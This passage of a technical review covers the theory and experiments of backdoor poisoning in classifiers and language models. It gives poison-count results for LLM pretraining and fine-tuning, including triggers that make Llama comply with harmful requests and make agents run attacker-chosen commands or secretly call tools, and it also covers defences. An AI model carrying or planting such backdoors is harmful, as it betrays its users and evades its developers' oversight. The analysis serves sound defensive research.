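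Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, studied when this interference reduces accuracy. They analysed a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, with the number of parameters a fixed multiple of the number of examples. They proved that the error of a perfectly fitted classifier shrinks as the data grows if the labels are correct, but never falls below a certain level if the labels are noisy. Stopping training early avoids this problem. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting with noisy labels had assumed that the number of parameters grows faster than the number of examples. When Wen and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on held-out images first rose and then fell, more sharply with more noise.

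Fitting background label noise often harms even large networks. A mislabelled frog looks like other frogs, so a network that memorises its label may also change its answers on similar images. Triggered images are easier to separate because normal images lack the trigger. Manoj and Blum's measure counts only the capacity a network can use without changing its answers on normal data.

### The attack in Manoj and Blum's framework

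The task has two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, each with at least 2% of the data. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers the model can represent, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of normal inputs, and $h^{*}$ is the true rule, which must belong to $\mathcal{H}$. The attacker knows all three and chooses a target label $y^{*}$, a trigger $T$ from a permitted set, and a number $m$. The trigger must not change the true label of a normal input. For example, a frog with a patch is still a frog.

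The attacker then draws $m$ random examples of the other class, adds the trigger, labels them $y^{*}$ and puts them in the training set. The attacker can't select especially useful images. The learner picks any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest errors on the combined set, a rule known as empirical risk minimisation.

For the attack to succeed, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ must fit the combined set without error, so that the attack can't be detected from the training error. The chosen classifier must also, with high probability, give the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs from the other class, however many clean examples the learner has. If the clean set is large enough, the classifier will also do well on normal inputs.

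A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Clean inputs are either $(1, 0)$, in the positive class, or $(-1, 0)$, in the negative class. The trigger adds 3 to the second coordinate, and the target label is negative, so every poisoned example is the point $(1, 3)$ with a negative label. A linear classifier with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ computes the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and answers with its sign. The weights $(1, -1)$ give these scores:

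| Input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, clean | $1$ | positive, correct |
| $(-1, 0)$, clean | $-1$ | negative, correct |
| $(1, 3)$, triggered | $1 - 3 = -2$ | negative, the target label |

With $w_1 = 1$, any $w_2$ below $-1/3$ makes the model label $(1, 3)$ negative and $(1, 0)$ positive. The second coordinate is zero in every clean input, like the corner pixel in BadNets, so the attacker's examples can determine $w_2$. A model that takes only the first coordinate has no such free weight. It receives the same input for $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, so it can't label them differently.

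### Memorisation capacity

Memorisation capacity is the number of separate regions of inputs that a model could label in any way at all without changing its answers on normal data. Formally, a model class can memorise $k$ regions on top of $h^{*}$ if there are $k$ non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$, with no overlap, such that for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k \in \{-1, +1\}$ some classifier $h \in \mathcal{H}$ satisfies

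$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) = h^{*}(x)\right] = 1$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest such $k$. The regions must have probability zero under $\mathcal{D}$, because if normal inputs fell in a region with positive probability, at least one way of labelling it would disagree with $h^{*}$ too often.

In their slides, Manoj and Blum give an example with three-bit inputs. Every normal input ends in 0. A decision list, which applies rules in order, can start with "if the last bit is 1, answer with the target label" and otherwise follow the true rule. The model can label inputs ending in 1 either way.

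In the two-dimensional example, the capacity is 1. $w_1$ must be positive to keep the clean answers correct, and we can set it to 1 because only the sign of the score matters. As $w_2$ increases, each point's score changes sign at most once. Two points can therefore receive at most three of the four possible label combinations, so the classifier can't memorise two regions.

A model class's memorisation capacity can never exceed its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The limit holds because the class can label one point from each memorised region in every possible way. The VC dimension does not depend on the task, whereas memorisation capacity counts only what the model can still memorise once it has the normal answers right.

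To apply the measure to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only regions that a permitted trigger can produce from normal inputs of one class. A successful attack exists if this restricted capacity is at least 1, and no attack can meet their conditions if it is zero.

To prove the second result, suppose an attack succeeds, and consider the region of all triggered inputs from the other class. If normal inputs fell in this region with positive probability, the backdoored classifier would get most of them wrong, and with enough clean examples the learner would have rejected it. So normal inputs must fall there with probability zero. The backdoored classifier gives the region the target label and the true rule gives it the other one, while both agree on normal data. The model can therefore label the region either way, so its capacity is at least 1.

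### Why the number of poisoned examples does not grow with the clean set

In ordinary training, clean examples can reduce the influence of poisoned ones on the weights. Manoj and Blum analyse a learner that has to fit every training example, so it must fit a hundred poisoned examples even when there are a million clean ones. The attacker only needs enough poisoned examples for the trigger to also work on new inputs.

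A simplified case shows how many that is. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains $N$ classifiers, and call one a failure for the attacker if it withholds the target label from more than a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs. Such a classifier fits $m$ random poisoned examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any of the failures fits them all is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\eta$, the attacker needs

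$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln \frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

With a million classifiers, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives 185 poisoned examples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the clean set. More clean examples rule out more classifiers, but non-zero capacity guarantees that at least one still fits all the clean and poisoned examples. The learner therefore always finds a classifier that fits all 185 poisoned examples, however many clean examples it has.

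Most model classes contain infinitely many classifiers. For these, Manoj and Blum's bound has the VC dimension in place of $\ln N$, so the number of poisoned examples is of order $(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln(1/\eta))/\varepsilon$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the size of the clean set, so the poison fraction can be arbitrarily small if the clean set is large enough. Experiments on language models have also found that the number is nearly constant. This finding motivated *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), which points out that Manoj and Blum's result does not give the trade-off between poison fraction and trigger strength.

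### How much room different models have

For linear classifiers, unused input dimensions provide room for backdoors. If inputs have $d$ dimensions but normal data occupy only an $s$-dimensional subspace, and a margin separates the classes, the capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if a linear classifier distinguishes two handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, and 60 of those pixels are dark in every normal image, its capacity is at least 60. The proof gives each unused direction a weight large enough to override the highest score a clean input can reach, as $w_2$ does in the two-dimensional example.

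If there are enough unused dimensions, the attacker doesn't need to know which ones they are, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given low-dimensional subspace. Manoj and Blum proved that a random trigger works with high probability once $d$ exceeds a number of order $s \log s$ divided by the square of the margin.

A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label, so the 60 dark pixels could allow 60. Different attackers could plant them. Each trigger needs its own poisoned examples, but only slightly more than it would need alone, because $k$ enters the formula only through its logarithm.

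At the other extreme, capacity can be zero. Manoj and Blum's example is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, with clean data spread throughout a convex body, a solid shape without dents or holes. For instance, clean points might evenly fill a disc centred on the origin, with each point's true label given by the sign of its first coordinate. To label the point $(1, 3)$ negative, the classifier has to turn its boundary by more than 18 degrees, which would mislabel over 10% of the clean points. Relabelling any other region also mislabels some clean points, so there is no room for a backdoor.

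However, a model can have spare capacity even when normal data fill the whole space, because it can be more flexible than the true rule requires. Suppose inputs can be any number between 0 and 1, and the true rule switches between the two labels $s$ times along the interval. If the model can switch $d$ times, it can use two of the extra switches to isolate a single point and give that point either label. Its spare capacity is therefore at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. The example is somewhat artificial, since the memorised regions in the proof are single points and a trigger would have to move every input of a class onto one of them.

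### What the theory leaves out

The theory assumes that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels all normal data correctly and that training reaches zero error. Background label noise violates these assumptions. If annotators label $(1, 0)$ positive once and negative another time, no classifier can fit both labels. Zhang and colleagues showed that a large network can fit noisy labels when no two images are identical. But the fitted network may differ from the true rule on normal inputs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

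Results on a related problem show how much it can matter whether a perfect classifier exists. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can alter a fraction $\phi$ of the training set and wants the model to get one particular test input wrong, without any trigger. Earlier work showed that if a perfect classifier exists, the best learner can keep its error to order $\mathrm{VC} \cdot \phi$. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that if none exists, the attacker can force an extra error of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC} \cdot \phi}$. With a VC dimension of 10 and one altered example in 10,000, these errors are 0.1% and about 3%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The attacker can do more damage in the second case because, when the labels for an input are almost evenly split, altering a few can change the majority. Noisy data therefore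 help the attacker in this problem, but the proof does not cover backdoors.

Zero capacity also doesn't guarantee safety in practice. Suppose the second coordinate of clean inputs in the two-dimensional example is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any classifier with a non-zero $w_2$ now gets some clean inputs wrong, so the capacity is zero and no attack can succeed by Manoj and Blum's definition. Yet the weights $(1, -1)$ fail on a clean input only when its second coordinate is at least ten standard deviations from zero, which happens about once in $10^{23}$ inputs. The theorem rules out the attack only because the definition requires an attack to work for clean sets of any size, including impossibly large ones.

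Flynn and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their normal data varied in every direction, and training penalised large weights instead of requiring a perfect fit. Triggers still influenced the trained classifier. Stronger triggers in training even increased clean accuracy, because they made the poisoned examples easier to separate from the rest. So a backdoor doesn't require a completely unused direction.

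### Exposing poisoned data by limiting the weights

A learner can also deliberately limit its spare capacity. Manoj and Blum show how to do this for linear classifiers, using the margin $\gamma$, the greatest distance a boundary can keep from all clean inputs. The learner requires a score of at least 1 on every positive example and at most $-1$ on every negative one, and limits the length of the weight vector to $1/\gamma$. Some classifier satisfies these constraints on the clean data, but none does on the combined set if there are enough clean and poisoned examples and the trigger moves inputs by no more than $\gamma$.

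Suppose some weight vector $w$ met the requirements and the target label were positive. With enough examples of both kinds, there would be a negative input that scores at most $-1$ without the trigger and at least 1 with it, so the trigger would have to raise the score by at least 2. A trigger of length $\gamma$ can raise it by at most $\gamma \lVert w \rVert$, so $w$ would need a length of at least $2/\gamma$, twice the limit.

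In the two-dimensional example the margin is 1, so the weights can have a length of at most 1, and only $(1, 0)$ fits the clean inputs within that limit. The trigger has length 3, which is more than the theorem covers, but the limit still exposes it because fitting the point $(1, 3)$ as well would take weights of length at least 1.20. The minimum length of the weights would be 2.24 for a trigger of length 1 and 1.02 for a trigger of length 10. A learner that did not know the margin exactly and set the limit at 1.25 would therefore expose only the trigger of length 1.

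The test detects that something is wrong but doesn't identify the poisoned examples. An ordinary mislabelled example would also make the requirements impossible to meet, so on data with background label noise the test would raise an alarm whether or not there had been an attack.

Manoj and Blum have a similar result for adversarial training, in which the learner looks for a classifier that is right on every example under every permitted trigger. If the best such classifier still has a high loss, the training set must contain many poisoned examples. In their experiment on handwritten digits, this loss rose with the poison fraction. But the result holds only if the learner knows which triggers are possible and, again, the data fit a perfect rule.

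Capacity also affects how well backdoors can be detected after training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a classifier's answer on one randomly chosen input and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the others. A defender then sees either the original classifier with a normal input or the altered one with the chosen input, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can become almost certain only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The defender has to infer what the answer should be from the classifier's answers on other inputs, and these reveal little if the model is very flexible.

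For deep networks, Manoj and Blum's formula gives a far larger number of poisoned examples than attackers need in practice. The two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues has 103,072 parameters and can label 50,000 different images in any way, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives on the order of 500,000 poisoned examples, ten times the size of CIFAR-10, while Turner and colleagues needed about 75. The formula covers even a learner that picks the worst classifier among all those that fit the data, and real training apparently learns the trigger from far fewer examples. Manoj and Blum warn that arguments from VC dimension can't explain how neural networks generalise. Taken literally, the formula would also mean that more flexible models need more poisoned examples, not fewer.

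## Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples?

Larger language models seem to learn a backdoor more easily than smaller ones from the same training data. But in practice, developers train larger models on more data, and the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs then stays roughly constant over the range researchers have tested. Manoj and Blum's sample bound, which grows with a model's flexibility, predicts neither result.

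### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes experiments that planted backdoors in language models during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in these experiments. Larger models are usually trained on more text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

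The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained separate versions of the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

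Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test for this, Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict. The text was already visibly degraded at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

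The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference, but the results did not clearly differ. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at each size, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

One likely reason is that ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. A second set of experiments fits this explanation. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison fraction between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

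The number needed did rise when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch. They suspect the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and fifty poisoned examples in one batch contribute to only one update.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A formula fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold larger dataset requires only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold beyond their data.

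### How constant is the number?

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. With a learning rate 16 times as high, which makes each training step larger, the number needed fell from 90 to 20.

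The pretraining result is also less precise than "near-constant" implies. The experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the minimum could be 110 for one model size and 240 for another. The amount of clean text also increased with model size. Larger models might need fewer poisoned documents when the amount of clean text is fixed, but the extra clean text could have hidden this effect by diluting the poison.

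The extra runs with the two smaller models help to separate the effects of model size and dilution. Within each size, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the attack, so dilution appears to be weak. If so, model size had little dilution to offset, and it probably had only a weak effect on this particular backdoor.

Other backdoors need very different numbers of examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model answer "Sure" to prompts with the trigger. The threshold was similar for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

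*SilentCall* (2026) studies a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent secretly calls a software tool. It fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times and found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, predicted whether the backdoor was installed. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when they made up nearly half of the training data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

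Clean examples still mattered in *SilentCall* because they taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. If poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor was no longer hidden. A larger clean dataset can therefore help the attacker by limiting the backdoor behaviour to inputs that contain the trigger.

A model can also lose a backdoor it has learned. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training of the same kind brought it close to zero in Pythia.

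### Larger models trained on the same data

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of model size by pretraining models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose.

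The two triggers tested were a file path containing a particular company's name and a rare string of symbols. The table gives attack success rates after all training, for poisoned documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

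The poisoned models performed as well as unpoisoned models of the same size on normal tasks. The success rates are higher than a single attempt would give, because Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent ran the command at least once. An agent that ran the command in 5% of independent attempts would score 81%.

This is the clearest evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but it doesn't show that they learn a backdoor from fewer examples. The attack rarely succeeded immediately after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which users address an agent. It succeeded more often once they had. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The smaller models might have learned the backdoor equally well and then lost it.

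The same experiments show that the required number can be far above 250. For the largest model and the rare string, reducing the poison from about 500,000 documents (a fraction of 0.1%) to 2,500 cut the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. These figures come from single runs, and an intermediate amount of poison gave an even lower rate, 0.8%. Still, with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, the backdoor rarely worked. The behaviour was more complicated than in their experiments, and the backdoor also had to survive three further stages of training.

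*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares the number of examples more directly, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, with the same or slightly better performance on normal inputs. The comparison used three random seeds for most counts below 20 poisoned examples and only one seed from 20 upwards.

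Souly and colleagues also cite Bowen and colleagues, who found larger language models more susceptible to poisoning. Together, these results suggest that size probably increases vulnerability to at least some backdoors. But the effect was not apparent for the "Sure" backdoor, and Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

### Why learning features makes weak triggers work

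Seddik and Seddik suggest a mathematical reason why neural networks might be easy to backdoor. They calculate how strong a trigger must be at a given poison fraction, and compare a model that learns its own features with one whose features are fixed. A feature is a quantity that the model computes from its input and uses to produce an answer.

Their normal data form two clouds of points, one for each class, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Within each cloud, the points follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread in both classes. The attacker takes a share $p$ of the positive class, moves each point a distance $a$ in the trigger direction $v$, and changes its label to negative. The training data then consist of three clouds:

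| Cloud | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | $(1-p)/2$ | $\mu$ | $+1$ |
| Clean negative | $1/2$ | $-\mu$ | $-1$ |
| Poisoned | $p/2$ | $\mu + a v$ | $-1$ |

The poison fraction $p$ is the share of the positive class that is poisoned, so it is twice the poisoned share of the whole training set. The distance $a$ is the trigger strength, which is the same in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues varied trigger strength only in training, which is how a stronger trigger could backfire in their experiments.

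The model is a single quadratic neuron, which adds one squared feature to an ordinary linear classifier:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{b}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

The model classifies an input $x$ as positive if $f(x)$ is above zero. The feature $u \cdot x$ measures how far the input lies along a direction $u$, and $b$ is the weight on the square of this feature. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label.

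Suppose first that $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed. With many input dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so adding the trigger barely changes the feature. Training then gives the squared term almost no weight, and the model is effectively a linear classifier.

When $p$ is small, training gives the trigger direction a negative weight proportional to $p a$. A triggered test input lies a distance $a$ along this direction, so the trigger lowers its score by an amount proportional to $p a \times a = p a^2$. To keep this amount constant as $p$ falls, the attacker must increase $a$ in proportion to $p^{-1/2}$.

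If the model learns its feature, $u$ can line up with the trigger. For small $p$, training gives the squared term a negative weight proportional to $p a^2$. The trigger also raises the squared feature by an amount proportional to $a^2$, so it lowers the score by an amount proportional to $p a^2 \times a^2 = p a^4$. As $p$ shrinks, the attacker now only needs to increase $a$ in proportion to $p^{-1/4}$.

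Seddik and Seddik also derive the attack success rate for very small poison fractions. It depends on two numbers. $S$ is the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, divided by the spread of the data in that direction. $T$ converts the strength of the trigger into the same kind of unit, so a trigger of strength $a$ moves an input by $aT$ units of spread. If the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the success rate is

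$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\, r\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{p\,(aT)^2}{p\,(aT)^2 + 2} \qquad r_{\text{learned}} = \frac{p\,(aT)^4}{p\,(aT)^4 + 4}$$

To find the strength needed for a success rate $q$, one calculates the value of $r$ that gives this rate, $\kappa$, and solves for $a$:

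$$\kappa = \frac{S\left(S + \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)}{1 + 2S^2}$$

$$a_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,p}\right)^{1/2} \qquad a_{\text{learned}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,p}\right)^{1/4}$$

Take $S = 1.5$, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, together with $T = 1$ and a target of 90% success. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, $\kappa$ is $1.5 \times 2.78 / 5.5$, or about 0.76. The required strengths are:

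| Poison fraction within the class | Fixed features | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 |

When the poison is a hundred times rarer, the trigger has to be ten times as strong with fixed features but only about three times as strong with a learned one. The formulas are less accurate at the larger poison fraction. For the learned feature, the formula gives 6.0 at $p = 0.01$, compared with 7.7 from the exact solution of the model, and 18.8 at $p = 0.0001$, compared with 19.4. In both cases the success rate cannot exceed 98.5%, however strong the trigger is.

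Setting $u$ equal to the trigger direction is a simplification. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ along with the other parameters, its alignment with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum, and was lower for stronger triggers. The success rate stayed within three percentage points of the best that any direction could achieve.

### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on pairs of classes from three image collections: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and spread of the images in each pair and sampled 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with the same average and spread. Poison fractions ranged from 0.01 to 0.36. The required trigger strength closely followed the predicted powers, about $-1/2$ for the linear model and $-1/4$ for the quadratic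 neuron.

At a poison fraction of 0.01 and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rates were:

| Data | Linear model | Quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 53% |

Sampling from Gaussian clouds guarantees that the theory's main assumption holds, so these tests are weak evidence about real photographs. Clean accuracy on MNIST also differed, for unexplained reasons, between the linear model (85%) and the quadratic neuron (97%). Under the theory, the two should be almost equal at such low poison fractions, so something besides the learned feature may have differed between the models.

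A further experiment used a neural network, trained once with fixed features and once with learned ones. Learning features reduced the required trigger strength at every poison fraction, on all three image collections and on synthetic data. This is evidence that the effect has the same direction in a neural network as in the single neuron.

### What the theory says about size and dilution

The theory isolates the effect of feature learning and doesn't address model size. Both versions of the neuron receive the same inputs, and neither calculation varies the number of parameters. A single neuron can learn a feature, so a model doesn't need to be large to benefit from the lower power. The theory could explain why larger models are more vulnerable only if they also learn features more readily, which Seddik and Seddik do not test.

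The theory also predicts that a fixed trigger becomes less effective as the poison fraction falls. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time, and the clean data then grow 22-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, as happened from Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest. With $S = 1.5$, the formulas give a new success rate of about 15%. The drop is the same for fixed and learned features, because the poison fraction enters both formulas in the same way when trigger strength is fixed.

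Feature learning makes the loss easier to reverse. The attacker could return to 90% by making the trigger 2.2 times as strong, instead of the 4.7 times needed with fixed features. But Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger, and it worked equally well in the largest model. Feature learning therefore reduces the mismatch between the theory and the near-constant number of documents but does not eliminate it.

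The difference may come from the kind of trigger. In the Gaussian model, clean inputs vary along the trigger direction, so every clean example limits the weight the model can give the trigger. The less they vary, the larger $T$ becomes and the weaker the trigger can be while still working. (Seddik and Seddik's commentary states the reverse, but the relationship given here follows from their definition of $T$ and agrees with Flynn and colleagues' finding.) For a string that never occurs in clean text, $T$ would be close to infinite, and a weak trigger could work at almost any poison fraction. The string would then be much like the corner pixel in BadNets, although a language model is far more complicated than a single neuron.

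The theory also assumes unlimited data and complete training, so it does not include the number of poisoned examples. A language model trained on each document only once may still be far from the best fit when training ends. In that case, the number of updates that contain the trigger could matter more than the poison fraction.

### Restricting simple classifiers and smaller networks

If extra capacity makes a backdoor possible, limiting it might prevent one. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested this with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. For simple classifiers, they minimised

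$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + s\,L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the first two terms are the losses on clean and poisoned examples. Raising $\lambda$ makes the model simpler. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 gradually introduces the poisoned examples, and the backdoor learning curve shows how quickly the loss on triggered test inputs falls as this happens. A steep drop at small $s$ means that the model learns the backdoor easily.

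They trained linear classifiers and more flexible ones to distinguish pairs of classes, using 1,500 training images for each pair. Weakly regularised models learned the backdoor faster than strongly regularised ones. Linear models needed larger weights to learn it, and strong regularisation prevents the weights from growing. The most flexible models could learn the backdoor without becoming more complex.

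Cinà and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and still found settings where clean accuracy was high and the backdoor usually failed. They recommend regularising as much as possible and accepting a small loss of accuracy. But larger or more visible triggers left fewer settings that were both accurate and safe.

Cinà and colleagues also compared two neural networks on the ten classes of ImageNette, one with 18 layers and one with 50 layers and about twice as many parameters. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of both on the poisoned data for 10 or 50 epochs.

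| Poison fraction | Epochs | Attack success, 18 layers | Attack success, 50 layers | Clean accuracy, 18 layers | Clean accuracy, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 72% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 53% | 81% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 94% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 95% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every case. At the lower poison fraction, it was more vulnerable after 10 epochs than the smaller network was after 50. Tripling the poison fraction almost eliminated the difference in attack success. The smaller network still learned the backdoor, and its clean accuracy was one to three percentage points lower.

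This attack was also harder to learn than a conventional one because it changed each class to the next one in the list, so the networks had to learn ten associations instead of one. The larger network might have less of an advantage with a backdoor that has a single target label. The networks also differ in design, so parameter count may not be the whole explanation.

### Stopping a language model from fitting too closely

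In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on poisoned text and found that it learned the normal task before the backdoor. They therefore tried to make it learn only the normal task by reducing the model's capacity, the number of epochs or the learning rate.

Li and colleagues found the opposite order in most of their attacks on image classifiers, where the models learned the poisoned examples first. Pretraining may explain the difference, because a pretrained model already has useful features for the normal task. Zhu, Qin and colleagues also found that an image network pretrained on ImageNet learned the normal task first when they used a low learning rate and a patch as the trigger.

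To reduce capacity, they left RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained an adapter. They generated all the adapter's weights from a short list of numbers, whose length they called the bottleneck dimension. In a test on film reviews with meaningless words as triggers, reducing this dimension from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The remaining successes may be mostly ordinary mistakes, since the model also misclassified about 6% of reviews without triggers.

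Other triggers were harder to suppress. The next table gives results on the same reviews for two triggers, a sentence and a biblical writing style, using another type of adapter.

| Bottleneck dimension | Trigger sentence: attack success | Trigger sentence: clean accuracy | Writing style: attack success | Writing style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 94.6% | 86% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 94.0% | 62% | 94.0% |
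| 2 | 65% | 92.4% | 59% | 92.6% |
| 1 | 42% | 92.8% | 61% | 91.4% |

Even the strictest limit left both backdoors working in a large share of cases, and it lowered clean accuracy by about two to three percentage points. With a bottleneck dimension of 1, triggers based on sentence structure still succeeded 42% of the time when 10% of the data were poisoned and 66% of the time when 20% were. In the image network, reducing the number of epochs and the learning rate weakened the patch backdoor but did not stop one that blended a pattern into the whole picture.

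This method probably doesn't reduce what the model can represent. It trains the layer that turns the short list into adapter weights, so training can produce any set of weights, even from a list with one number. A smaller bottleneck probably slows learning instead, which would explain why fewer epochs and a lower learning rate had similar effects. The experiments are therefore better evidence that stopping early can prevent a backdoor than that a model with less capacity can't learn one.

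This defence also does more harm than clean accuracy shows. In another experiment, Zhu, Qin and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles and trained one model to classify both, without any poisoned examples. Reducing the bottleneck dimension from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news articles. The restriction suppresses whatever is rare in the training data, including things the owner wants the model to learn.

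## What happens when the rest of the training labels are noisy too?

Ordinary labelling errors seem to do little to stop a strong backdoor. An attacker can also create a backdoor without changing any images, by carefully choosing wrong labels. Training methods for noisy labels can help to remove triggers, but they fail if they assume that the examples the network fits first are correctly labelled, because poisoned examples are often among them. One effective defence learns the network's features without using the labels.

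### Random errors in a poisoned dataset

In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of background label noise directly. They changed 25% of the training labels at random and then poisoned 10% of the examples. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and recordings of spoken commands, with four attacks on each. The table gives the range across the four attacks.

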